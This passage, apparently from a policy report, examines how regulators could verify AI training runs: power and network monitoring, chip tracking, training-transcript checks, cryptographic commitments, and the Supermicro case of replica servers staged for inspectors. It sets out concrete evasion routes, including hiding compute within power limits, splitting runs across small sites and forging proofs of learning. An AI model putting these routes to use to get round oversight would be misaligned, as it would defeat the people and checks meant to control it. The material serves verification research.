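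The experiments in this field also come from a small group of connected researchers. Kimpson and Gargiulo both used a single H200 hosted by the same company. Baker and Kulp co-wrote the 2025 report that recommended power sensors; Baker is also an author of the simulation study, and Kulp worked with Gargiulo. Rahman, Scher and Naci Cankaya, who also designs verification systems, all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). These ties are not improper, and the researchers published results that count against their methods. But no team without a stake in these proposals has yet tried to break them at a working data center.

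### How much work a power meter can miss

Detecting that a site is training a model is easier than measuring how much computing it did. The energy a chip needs for one operation depends on the numbers it multiplies, their format, the chip's voltage and where the data is stored. The developer controls all of these, so it can run its declared work very efficiently and use the energy it saves for secret work without raising the total on the meter.

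Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much secret work this allows. In simplified form:

hidden work ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × declared work + overhead slack) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least that a secret one could use. The slack is energy that the developer can save on things such as fans and idle chips. Suppose the developer declares 50 operations, each plausibly using between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and there is no slack. If it gets each operation down to 1.0 units, it frees 20 units of energy use that the inspector has to accept as plausible. If each secret operation uses 0.5 units, the developer can run 40 of them. The secret work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

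On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of the machine's capacity. The limit can exceed 100% because secret work may use a faster number format than declared work. The 116% figure combines extremes that might not occur together, but the researchers constructed one schedule that could hide at least 41%. When the inspector could rerun the declared work at the observed clock speed and voltage, the limit fell to 5.9%.

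The example cluster's 10,000 chips could in theory perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the same percentages held there, hiding 41% of that would leave room for a secret run of 3.2 × 10^25, three times the EU threshold. With the 5.9% limit, a developer could hide at most 4.6 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. At a site with 100,000 chips, though, even 5.9% would be 4.6 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold. A power meter that is good enough for a small site may therefore be inadequate for the largest ones.

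Both limits assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place. Baker and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a strict form of compute accounting, which assumes that the declared work ran as efficiently as anyone knows how and makes the developer explain the remaining chip-hours. This would make an honest developer with inefficient software look as if it were hiding something.

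### Network taps and speed limits

Chips used to train a model together exchange far more data than chips used to answer questions. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of adjustments to a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes, while a token of text takes up a few bytes. An inspector can copy this traffic with a splitter, which diverts part of the light in an optical fiber. Splitters are cheap and common. The Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic.

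Network traffic reveals more than power use does, because it may contain a developer's code, data and customers' messages. Encryption would protect this information but would make copied traffic useless to an inspector without the key. Baker and colleagues say that the most thorough taps would require redesigning hardware next to the chips. None of the network proposals includes a measured detection rate like those for power monitoring.

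Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of reading it. A data center could connect its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. At 1 gigabit per second, sending 800 gigabytes takes almost two hours, whereas ordinary training sends that much every few seconds. The same link could carry about 30 million tokens of text a second, far more than 128 chips would produce. The inspector would need to check the cabling but wouldn't have to see any code. The cluster would be useless for large training runs, so this suits a site that the developer has declared for inference only.

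### Location and usage reports from the chip

Inspectors can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to messages from servers at known locations. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. The method can detect that someone has smuggled a chip to another continent, but not that they have moved it across town. Someone who extracts the chip's private key could also answer from a different machine.

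Chips could also count their own operations. Ansari compares three designs. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Another puts a separate supervising processor with the chip in a tamper-proof case. The cheapest reuses counters that chips already have for finding software faults, but the owner can access those through the chip's control software. Ten thousand security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but it is hard to make circuits that a determined owner with physical access can't defeat. Baker and colleagues point to past failures, including one in 2020 when a graduate student used a laptop to break one of Intel's security modules.

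| Method | What the inspector learns | Readiness | Value of a warning to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Movement of people and machines | Usable now | Low, if they already cover every exit |
| Site power meter | Total load, perhaps a large training run | Meters exist; only simulations of detection | Low, if the meter runs all year |
| Current probe on a chip | Type of work | Laboratory tests on single chips | High while the inspector records the reference |
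| Built-in telemetry | Type of work | Usable by cloud companies; not yet safe against owners | Low for a tenant, high for an owner who can forge readings |
| Network taps | Content of traffic, or only a commitment to it | Parts on sale; no test in a large AI cluster | Low after installation |
| Location replies | Rough distance from known servers | At least a year or two of development | Low |
| On-chip counters | Number of operations | Needs research | Low, if the counters are secure |

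### Three designs for a whole system

No single instrument covers everything, so several designs combine them. Baker and colleagues want six layers, each of which could reveal a violation if the others failed: security features in the chips, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. The human layers could be used first. Public credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, and any of these people might disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work and developers need fewer people.

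Scher and Thiergart rely more on physical access. They argue that inspection can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so inspectors could count and film chips now while engineers develop better tools. This is probably the most practical starting point for a regulator, but it requires a developer or a foreign government to let inspectors in. Until better tools exist, inspectors would also have only weak evidence of what the chips are computing.

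Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a more specific system that engineers could build largely from parts already on sale. It works as follows:

- Network taps send the inspector cryptographic commitments to all traffic in and out of a group of servers. The developer keeps the traffic itself.
- Later, the inspector picks some commitments at random, and the developer has to produce the matching traffic inside a sealed room at the data center.
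- Separate computers, trusted respectively by the developer, the inspector and a third party, rerun the work and check that it was permitted.
- Only a result on which they all agree leaves the room.

Because of the commitments, prior notice hardly matters unless the developer has bypassed the taps. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. At $30,000 a chip, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million for the example cluster.

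An optional test checks whether a server has spare memory for secret work. The inspector fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces. A server's own memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector can measure this difference over a data center's network. Filling the main memory would also interrupt normal work for tens of minutes, and filling the disks would take hours.

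The three designs make different assumptions about physical security. Baker and colleagues would put sensors in cases that show tampering, have both sides vet them, and take some apart at random. Scher and Thiergart rely either on cameras and guarded perimeters to keep declared chips from leaving, or on chips whose keys nobody can steal. Cankaya's design relies least on seals and secret keys. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other, even after inspecting it, and both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts such as splitters. But someone has to constantly watch the building's perimeter, the taps' cables and everyone who touches a machine.

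Cankaya's system is better suited to inference than to training. The servers that answer users' questions can work in groups of a few hundred chips, with a tap on each group's connection to the outside. A large training run may need the whole cluster inside one boundary, and taps on that boundary would miss the data passing between chips. Engineers are still studying the alternative, which is to tap the much faster links inside the cluster. Hardware faults could also produce commitments that don't match, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to tell an accident from cheating.

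A regulator checking a company could use a simpler system than any of these. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents that can spend billions of dollars on evasion, and Cankaya assumes a government working with all its companies. A developer under European or Californian law is a weaker opponent, and its employees can go to prison for destroying evidence. A register of chips, a utility's meter and a cloud company's telemetry might be enough to make cheating too risky.

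### Finding undeclared sites

All these instruments are useless at a data center inspectors don't know about. A large one is hard to hide because it needs power, cooling and construction work, though the building may look ordinary. xAI put its first Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis and powered it partly with gas turbines. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center flew over the site with a thermal camera and found 33 turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said only 15 were running.

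The Memphis images show that thermal imaging can provide strong evidence against an official statement. But they came from an aircraft over a site that was already well known. Many governments would not allow such a flight, and thermal images from the free Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 meters, too coarse to count turbines. Thermal images also can't distinguish a data center training AI from a Bitcoin mine or, sometimes, a factory.

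Advance warning hardly affects satellite evidence, because a developer can't remove a building from archived images. It does matter for site visits, since a developer could remove the servers from a suspect site in the days before inspectors arrive, much as the containers disappeared from Turquzabad.

Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centers may work if inspectors look only for sites with more than 50,000 chips, each of which would draw about 80 megawatts. Utilities know who their largest customers are. A developer that runs its own gas turbines would not be in the utility's records, but it would be in the gas supplier's. Makers of transformers and cooling equipment could also provide leads. Smaller sites are much harder to find because the world has tens of thousands of data centers and only a few of them contain AI chips.

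The alternative is to track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples from manufacture to destruction. This approach is weakest for chips already in use. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so losing track of 1% of them would leave 15,000 to 20,000 chips unaccounted for, more than enough for the example cluster. Announcing the register would also warn developers, since anyone planning to cheat would have a reason to buy chips before it starts.

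### Training across many small clusters

A developer could also split a forbidden run among sites too small to attract attention. In ordinary training, chips exchange updates to the model at every step, which requires very fast links. Newer methods let sites train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges, which can then take place over the internet. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, with up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. The training took 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, about 1/170 of the EU threshold. Because that run was a public demonstration and is two years old, it is a poor guide to what a well-funded developer could do in secret now.

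A developer could split even a larger run among small sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours, and 500 chips provide 1.1 million in 90 days. Seven sites of that size would be enough if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency, or nine if it wasted a quarter of the computing time. Each would hold 63 servers and draw less than a megawatt, so it could fit in part of a warehouse. For 10^26 FLOP, the developer would need about 65 such sites, or seven with 5,000 chips each.

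The same methods weaken the speed limit that Scher and Thiergart propose for declared sites. If a training step takes ten seconds and the groups combine their results every 500 steps, they have 83 minutes to exchange data. Compressing 800 gigabytes to a quarter of their size would cut the transfer time at 1 gigabit per second to 27 minutes. The limit would have to be perhaps ten times tighter, which would still allow plenty of text traffic but less image and video traffic.

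Splitting a training run across several sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, so a register that tracks chips is still useful when satellites are not. Splitting also adds landlords, technicians and network contracts at every site, so more people might disclose the run. Inspectors who find one site should secure its network records first, because these may list the other sites' addresses.

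## Checking training logs and records

Hardware checks can show how many chips a developer has and roughly how heavily it used them. To learn which data and settings went into a model, an inspector depends on the developer's training logs and checkpoints. A log alone is weak evidence, because the developer writes it and can edit it. It becomes useful when an inspector can compare it with records the developer doesn't control, or can repeat part of the training and get the same result. Researchers have repeated training only for models far smaller than today's largest. Preventing last-minute edits is much easier, because the developer can deposit a short code computed from each day's log (a hash) before anyone announces an inspection.

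### Comparing a log with outside records

Suppose the developer of the example run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP wants to appear below the EU threshold, so its log lists 3,200 chips instead of 10,000. Over 90 days, the full cluster, which draws 16 megawatts, would use about 35 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while 3,200 chips would use about 11. If the developer rents its chips at $2 an hour each, the cloud company's invoices would total $43 million rather than $14 million. An inspector who counted the chips at the data center would find the other 6,800. The developer could say that it used the surplus for other work, but the inspector could then ask for the logs of that work.

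An inspector can use bills and chip counts to check how much computing took place, but not what it was for. Training a model on medical journals takes as much electricity as training it on the code of computer viruses. To check the data and settings, the inspector has to test the training itself. This is possible because anyone with a checkpoint, the next batch of data, the settings and the random seed can calculate the next checkpoint. A *training transcript* contains all of these for a whole run. A series of checkpoints is harder to fake than a loss curve, which a developer can draw in minutes, because each checkpoint has to match the one calculated from the checkpoint before it.

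### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using training transcripts to enforce rules on AI. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip also stores a hash of the copy, a short code that fixes its content.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every run and gives the inspector hashes of it.
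3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to identify the transcript of the run that produced those weights.
5. The developer loads that transcript onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There they re-run randomly chosen segments of the training.
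6. If the segments match, the inspector checks whether the run in the transcript obeyed the rules.

The snapshots let an inspector check the transcript against what the chips were running. Without them, a developer could hand over an accurate transcript of a permitted run and not disclose what its other chips were doing. The snapshots have to be taken at random times, because a developer that knew the schedule could load weights from a permitted run just before each one. Each snapshot is in effect an unannounced inspection that requires no travel. In Shavit's example, each chip takes a snapshot about once every ten days, and the whole cluster would take about 90,000 in 90 days.

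Inspectors would have to check only a small share of a developer's chips. If a developer had 100,000 H100s and the limit were about 10^25 FLOP, checking about 770 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run that reached twice the limit. If the limit were about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 chips would be enough. Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

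The scheme was a high-level design with several unsolved problems. Chips can't easily distinguish training a neural network from modeling the climate, so some would need an exemption. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the necessary security features. A developer could also present one long run as several short ones, each apparently starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the inspector can regenerate from a short seed. The largest gap was in the fifth step, because nobody could prove that re-running a few segments would expose every false transcript.

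### The cost of re-running a sample

If the developer of the 90-day run saved a checkpoint every hour, its transcript would have 2,160 segments. Suppose 5% of them are false. By the sampling formula from the theory of inspections, re-running 60 random segments finds at least one false segment about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

The inspector has to repeat 60 hours of training, less than 3% of the run. A trusted cluster with 500 chips, a twentieth of the number used in the original run, would need 50 days for this. If the developer saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, repeating 60 segments would take the cluster only about eight days, but the developer would have to store nearly 13,000 checkpoints. At roughly 5 terabytes each, including the extra data needed to resume training, they would fill about 65 petabytes.

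*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a way to save storage. The inspector picks an hour of training, the developer repeats it on its own cluster while saving checkpoints more often, and the inspector re-runs a small part of that hour. The developer has to commit to the full transcript before it learns which segments the inspector has picked. Otherwise, it could record those segments honestly and falsify the rest.

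Random re-runs are good at finding large lies, such as an understated compute total or a large undisclosed source of data, because these would probably affect many segments. They are much less likely to find a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers), which might affect only one. If only one of the 2,160 segments were false, a random sample of 60 would find it less than 3% of the time.

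### Forged proofs of learning

Shavit's fifth step builds on research into a different problem, namely how the owner of a stolen model can prove that they trained it. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) had the owner save checkpoints and the order of the data so that a verifier could repeat selected updates. They tested the method on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small pictures.

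Repeating the training never reproduced the weights exactly, so Jia and colleagues measured the error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two separately trained models. For ResNet-20, the error was about 0.001 after repeating a single step but more than 0.95 after repeating the whole run. A verifier therefore has to check short segments and accept small differences. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training.

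Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) refuted that claim about five months later in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, producing proofs that passed the checks with significantly less computation than honest proofs required. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that the checks were still not robust, and that provably fixing them depended on solving open problems in learning theory. The allowance for small differences causes much of the trouble, because forgers can exploit it too.

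A regulator needs an even stronger guarantee than the owner of a stolen model does. A thief wants to avoid the cost of training, but a developer hiding a forbidden run may be willing to pay twice that cost for a convincing false transcript. The developer also has the true transcript to work from. Shavit saw one advantage for the inspector, since the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing every test the inspector will apply. The IAEA likewise keeps some of its detection methods secret. An inspector who announces the date of a visit can therefore still surprise the developer with the choice of test.

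### Testing which data the model saw

Choi and colleagues designed tests that use less compute and cover the whole transcript. They found that a language model fits text unusually well just after training on it, but that this effect fades. An inspector can take 1% of the text claimed for each segment and measure the model's loss on it before and after that segment. If the developer really used that text, the loss should fall more than it does on text the model has never seen. Together with checks on the order of the data, these tests take about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

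The order matters because otherwise the developer could search for a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from a hash of the dataset, and the seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit in one document would produce an entirely different order.

Researchers trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, they secretly left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data, and their test consistently distinguished even small omissions from honest training. Their tests also detected transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented checkpoints.

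Secret additions are harder to find, because inspectors can't test the model on text they don't have. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to a single segment, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount, and re-running the segment confirmed the difference. They concede that their methods would miss both a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and small changes that insert a backdoor.

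The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates much of its data during training and nobody can fix its order in advance. This gap has become more serious since 2023 because reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of training compute.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Two chips can get different results from the same numbers because computers round after each addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with the large number, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds that to 1.01. Different types of chip add long lists in different orders, and training magnifies the differences over many steps. Standard software has settings meant to make results repeatable, but when Jia and colleagues used them for ResNet-20,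 the error over a full run fell only to about 0.6.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that removed differences in training results between three types of Nvidia chip. The developer and the auditor both calculate with extra digits and then round, which usually erases any disagreement. When a result falls so close to the midpoint that one side might round up and the other down, the auditor copies the developer's recorded choice. The final weights matched exactly for ResNet-50 and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

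The main drawback is the size of the record of rounding choices. For GPT-2, the record took up at least 18 megabytes per training step of 512 tokens, although the auditor needed almost none of it. At that rate, the record for the example run's 13 trillion tokens would take up about 460 petabytes, and a larger model would produce more per token.

Another approach is to make every chip do the arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (2025) uses this to settle disputes between two companies that have run the same training job. A referee narrows the disagreement to one step and then to one operation, and recomputes only that operation. Since both companies run the whole job, the total computation at least doubles.

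Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a whole language model of 1.61 billion parameters with such operations. Anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary processor or graphics chip and get exactly the same bits. The researchers work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in the technique because it wants to pool chips from many owners who don't trust one another.

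When a training step can be repeated exactly, checkers no longer need to allow for the small differences that forgers exploited. If the developer had added one undisclosed document, re-running the affected step would expose it, but a random sample of steps would usually miss that one. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will together cover the whole run, which is possible because it published all the data and code. A commercial developer is unlikely to publish all of that. Exact checks could also raise false alarms at a large site, since a chip that silently miscalculates once would make an honest step fail.

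In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present software that adds a fingerprint of each update to a signed chain of records and replays some updates at random on the developer's own machines as training proceeds. The outside verifier therefore needs much less computing power. For a model with 2.02 billion parameters, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. A 19% increase in training time would add about $8 million to the example run's $43 million rental bill.

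A cheater's chance of success is provably limited, but the practical version of the method also assumes that the developer can't copy or alter deliberately scrambled software on a machine it controls. That protection may be enough to keep researchers honest, which was the main aim, but a company hiding a forbidden run would have more time and money to attack it.

### Proofs that keep the training secret

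Re-running a segment normally requires access to the developer's data and weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid this by letting the developer prove a statement to the inspector without revealing the secret information behind it. For example, a developer might prove that a particular dataset and training method produced a particular model, while keeping the dataset and weights secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the inspector would still see the training method, because it is part of the statement being checked. Developers often regard that method as a trade secret.

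Such proofs take far too much computation for large models. Kaizen, one of the better-known systems, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years. Srivastava and colleagues put Kaizen's time at 22 minutes a step, but needed only six seconds to train the same step and audit it by repeating it. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system from 2025 that takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, one update of a model with 400 billion parameters could take 11 hours.

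*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers larger models by proving a narrower claim. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's score on that text without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. This could show that the developer hasn't swapped in a weaker model for the test, but it doesn't reveal how much computation or which data went into the model.

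*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an intermediate design called ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that dataset. Auditors can later request a calculation on either, such as a count of certain documents, along with a proof that the result is correct. The computation required remains an obstacle because the first proof still has to cover the training.

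### How far the tests are from a frontier run

The example run trains a model with 400 billion parameters. The experiments used much smaller ones:

| Source | Largest model tested | How many times smaller | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ResNet-50, 23 million parameters | 17,000 | Selected updates repeat approximately |
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million | 3,400 | The run repeats exactly on another type of chip |
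| Choi and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion | 400 | The model probably saw most of the claimed data |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Open-1B, 1.61 billion | 250 | Any chosen step repeats exactly |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | 200 | Recorded updates probably follow the declared method |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 31 | The finished model earns a stated score |

The gap in training compute is wider, because larger models also train on more text. By the usual formula, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, and the EU threshold is roughly 1.5 million times that. A model with 2.02 billion parameters would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP even if it trained on a trillion tokens, and the example run is around 2,500 times larger.

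Whether such a model is too small to be relevant depends on the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists compute limits from eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would forbid training runs above a limit on total compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also license or monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP upward. The recent experiments are close to that lower limit but far from the others.

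Some difficulties will probably grow with size. The inspector needs a trusted cluster that can hold the model, and the developer may use chips that nobody else has. Hardware also fails more often, and the developer has to record every restart correctly in the transcript. However, Choi and colleagues found that the temporary effect of recent training data becomes clearer in larger models, which helps the inspector. The gap is therefore mainly a reason to run tests on larger clusters, which developers could do with models that are no longer commercially valuable.

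### Depositing codes before a warning

A cryptographic commitment to a log works at any scale, because it doesn't involve repeating the training. Suppose a developer's log for 4 March records 9,984 chips in use for 24 hours. Joining the two figures gives 998424. A toy code for this number is its remainder after division by 97, which is 3. The developer deposits the 3 with a regulator that evening and keeps the log.

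If the developer later changes the entry to 3,200 chips, the number becomes 320024 and the remainder becomes 21. The regulator can see that the log has changed, even though it never had a copy. This toy code is easy to defeat, because many other entries also leave a remainder of 3. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, gives a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log with the same code. The developer should also add a secret random number to each entry. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short log by trying every plausible chip count.

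Each day's code can include the previous day's, so removing a day breaks the chain. Developers can also combine the codes in a *Merkle tree*, a hierarchy of hashes that lets them show one record without revealing the rest. Srivastava and colleagues use such a tree to store hashes of checkpoints. If an auditor repeats a run and gets a different result, the auditor and developer can compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the half where the difference began, and so on. With 2,160 checkpoints, they would need about a dozen comparisons to find where the difference began.

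Someone other than the developer has to record when each code arrived and accept only one per day. Otherwise, the developer could deposit codes for two versions of its log and later produce whichever suited it. The codes should cover checkpoints and data as well as ordinary log entries. An inspector can test a checkpoint by re-running the training, but can check a bare record of job times only against outside evidence such as the power bill.

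With this in place, a warning does little to help a developer rewrite old logs. If notice of an inspection arrives on Tuesday afternoon, the developer can still change Tuesday's log but not Monday's. If the logs provided all the evidence in the simple inspection game, and the codes kept the detection probability at 0.6 despite the notice, the expected cost of cheating would stay at about 120 instead of falling to 22. Announced visits would then deter cheating as effectively as unannounced ones.

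A developer could still use the warning to delete a log, and the log can't be restored from its deposited code. But the code would prove that the log had existed, so deleting it would clearly violate any standing retention order. Deposited codes also don't stop the developer from coaching its staff before the visit.

For a planned run, Shavit suggests an even earlier deposit, in which the developer would commit to its data and settings before training begins. At that point the developer can't know what weights the chips will capture in their snapshots, so it would have to invent any false transcript without knowing what it had to match. Like Choi and colleagues' fixed data order, this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning.

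### False logs and missing logs

A commitment, like the IAEA's mailbox declarations, can't expose a log that was false when the developer wrote it. But writing false entries every evening is harder than rewriting a log after a warning, because the entries must match future power bills and invoices, and the developer doesn't know which segments an inspector will choose.

Re-running training confirms that the declared data and code produce the declared checkpoint, but not that the data and code are what the developer says they are. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and call for tests that detect code and data designed to deceive an auditor who re-runs part of the training. Questioning an engineer who worked on the project might be more useful here than further calculation.

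A developer that trains a second model in secret keeps no log of it, and the transcript of the first model can still pass every test. To rule out a second run, inspectors have to account for the rest of the chips' time. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about a third of the example cluster's 90 days, so the developer would need verified transcripts for the other two thirds. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would need them for about 97% of the 90 days. Inspectors would therefore have to sample small jobs as well as large ones.

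The re-runs also help with this accounting, because they show how long each job should have taken. If the developer's log lists 2 million chip-hours for a job and the re-run suggests it should have taken 1.2 million, the other 800,000 need an explanation. The cause may just be slow software or repeated crashes, and inspectors could compare the gap with power readings to help them decide whether it is.

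Inspectors could also make the records themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors hash and time-stamp all data entering and leaving a data center, much as the network taps in Cankaya's design would. The developer then couldn't choose what to record, as it can when it writes its own log, and that choice is the main weakness of such logs. A run at an undeclared site would still leave no record for inspectors to check.

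## Documented cases of deceived or obstructed inspections

No inspector appears to have caught an AI developer with a false training log so far. In the closest known case, American prosecutors say three men filled a warehouse with fake AI servers to satisfy inspectors. Advance notice of the visits helped them. But in several well-documented cases from other industries, companies misled or obstructed inspectors who arrived without warning.

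### The Supermicro servers

Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. Exporters need a US license to send the most advanced of these chips, or servers containing them, to China. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The fullest official account is the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the claims about Liaw and Chang are still allegations.

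Prosecutors say the men had a company in Southeast Asia, called "Company-1" in the indictment, order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro delivered the servers through Taiwan, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that Company-1 was Thai and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was a recipient, which Alibaba denies.

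A server with eight such chips costs very roughly $400,000, so $510 million would buy about 1,275 servers with 10,200 chips. That is about the size of the example cluster. An FBI official quoted in the Justice Department's statement referred to "hundreds" of diverted servers, which is hard to reconcile with these sums. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the version from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, quotes the same official as referring to "significant quantities" instead.

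*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes Supermicro's compliance staff putting holds on shipments and starting audits as Company-1 bought more. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of controlling the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that Company-1 eventually became one of Supermicro's 15 largest buyers.

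### What the inspectors saw

Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the conspirators had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They brought in a team to set out the replicas and arranged its meals and vans, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest on charges of $2.5 billion*.

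At least one auditor may not have seen even the replicas in person. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* quotes the indictment, which describes an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense while Sun sent photos and videos of the staged servers. Scannell doesn't date this episode, but it probably happened during the August audit.

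The second visit was a post-shipment verification in December 2025, in which the Commerce Department checks that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for it. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attached them to the replicas and their boxes, and repacked the replicas in Supermicro's packaging. Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The Justice Department describes the staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not disclose whether it worked.

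The conspirators clearly knew about both visits in advance, but no public account gives how many days' notice they had. Making thousands of replicas must have taken weeks, so either Supermicro gave long notice of its audit or the conspirators started before they knew the date. Once the replicas existed, preparing for another visit would have been much quicker. If relabeling a server and its box took ten minutes, 20 people could have relabeled 2,000 servers in about 17 hours, so two days' notice would have been more than enough.

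### How prosecutors learned of it

The Justice Department hasn't disclosed what first led investigators to the scheme. The best evidence it has published is surveillance footage of Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas. Prosecutors also describe the conspirators' encrypted messages about quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to deceive the compliance team. It isn't clear when investigators obtained the footage or the messages, so they may have suspected Company-1 before the December inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months after that inspection.

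Supermicro's own checks don't seem to have uncovered the scheme. In 2024 a director led a review of 11 export transactions that the company's former auditor, EY, had flagged, and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. Part of the alleged scheme dates from that year. If 5% of all sales were diversions, even a random sample of 11 would have included at least one only about 43% of the time. The reviewer would still have had to recognize that the paperwork was false.

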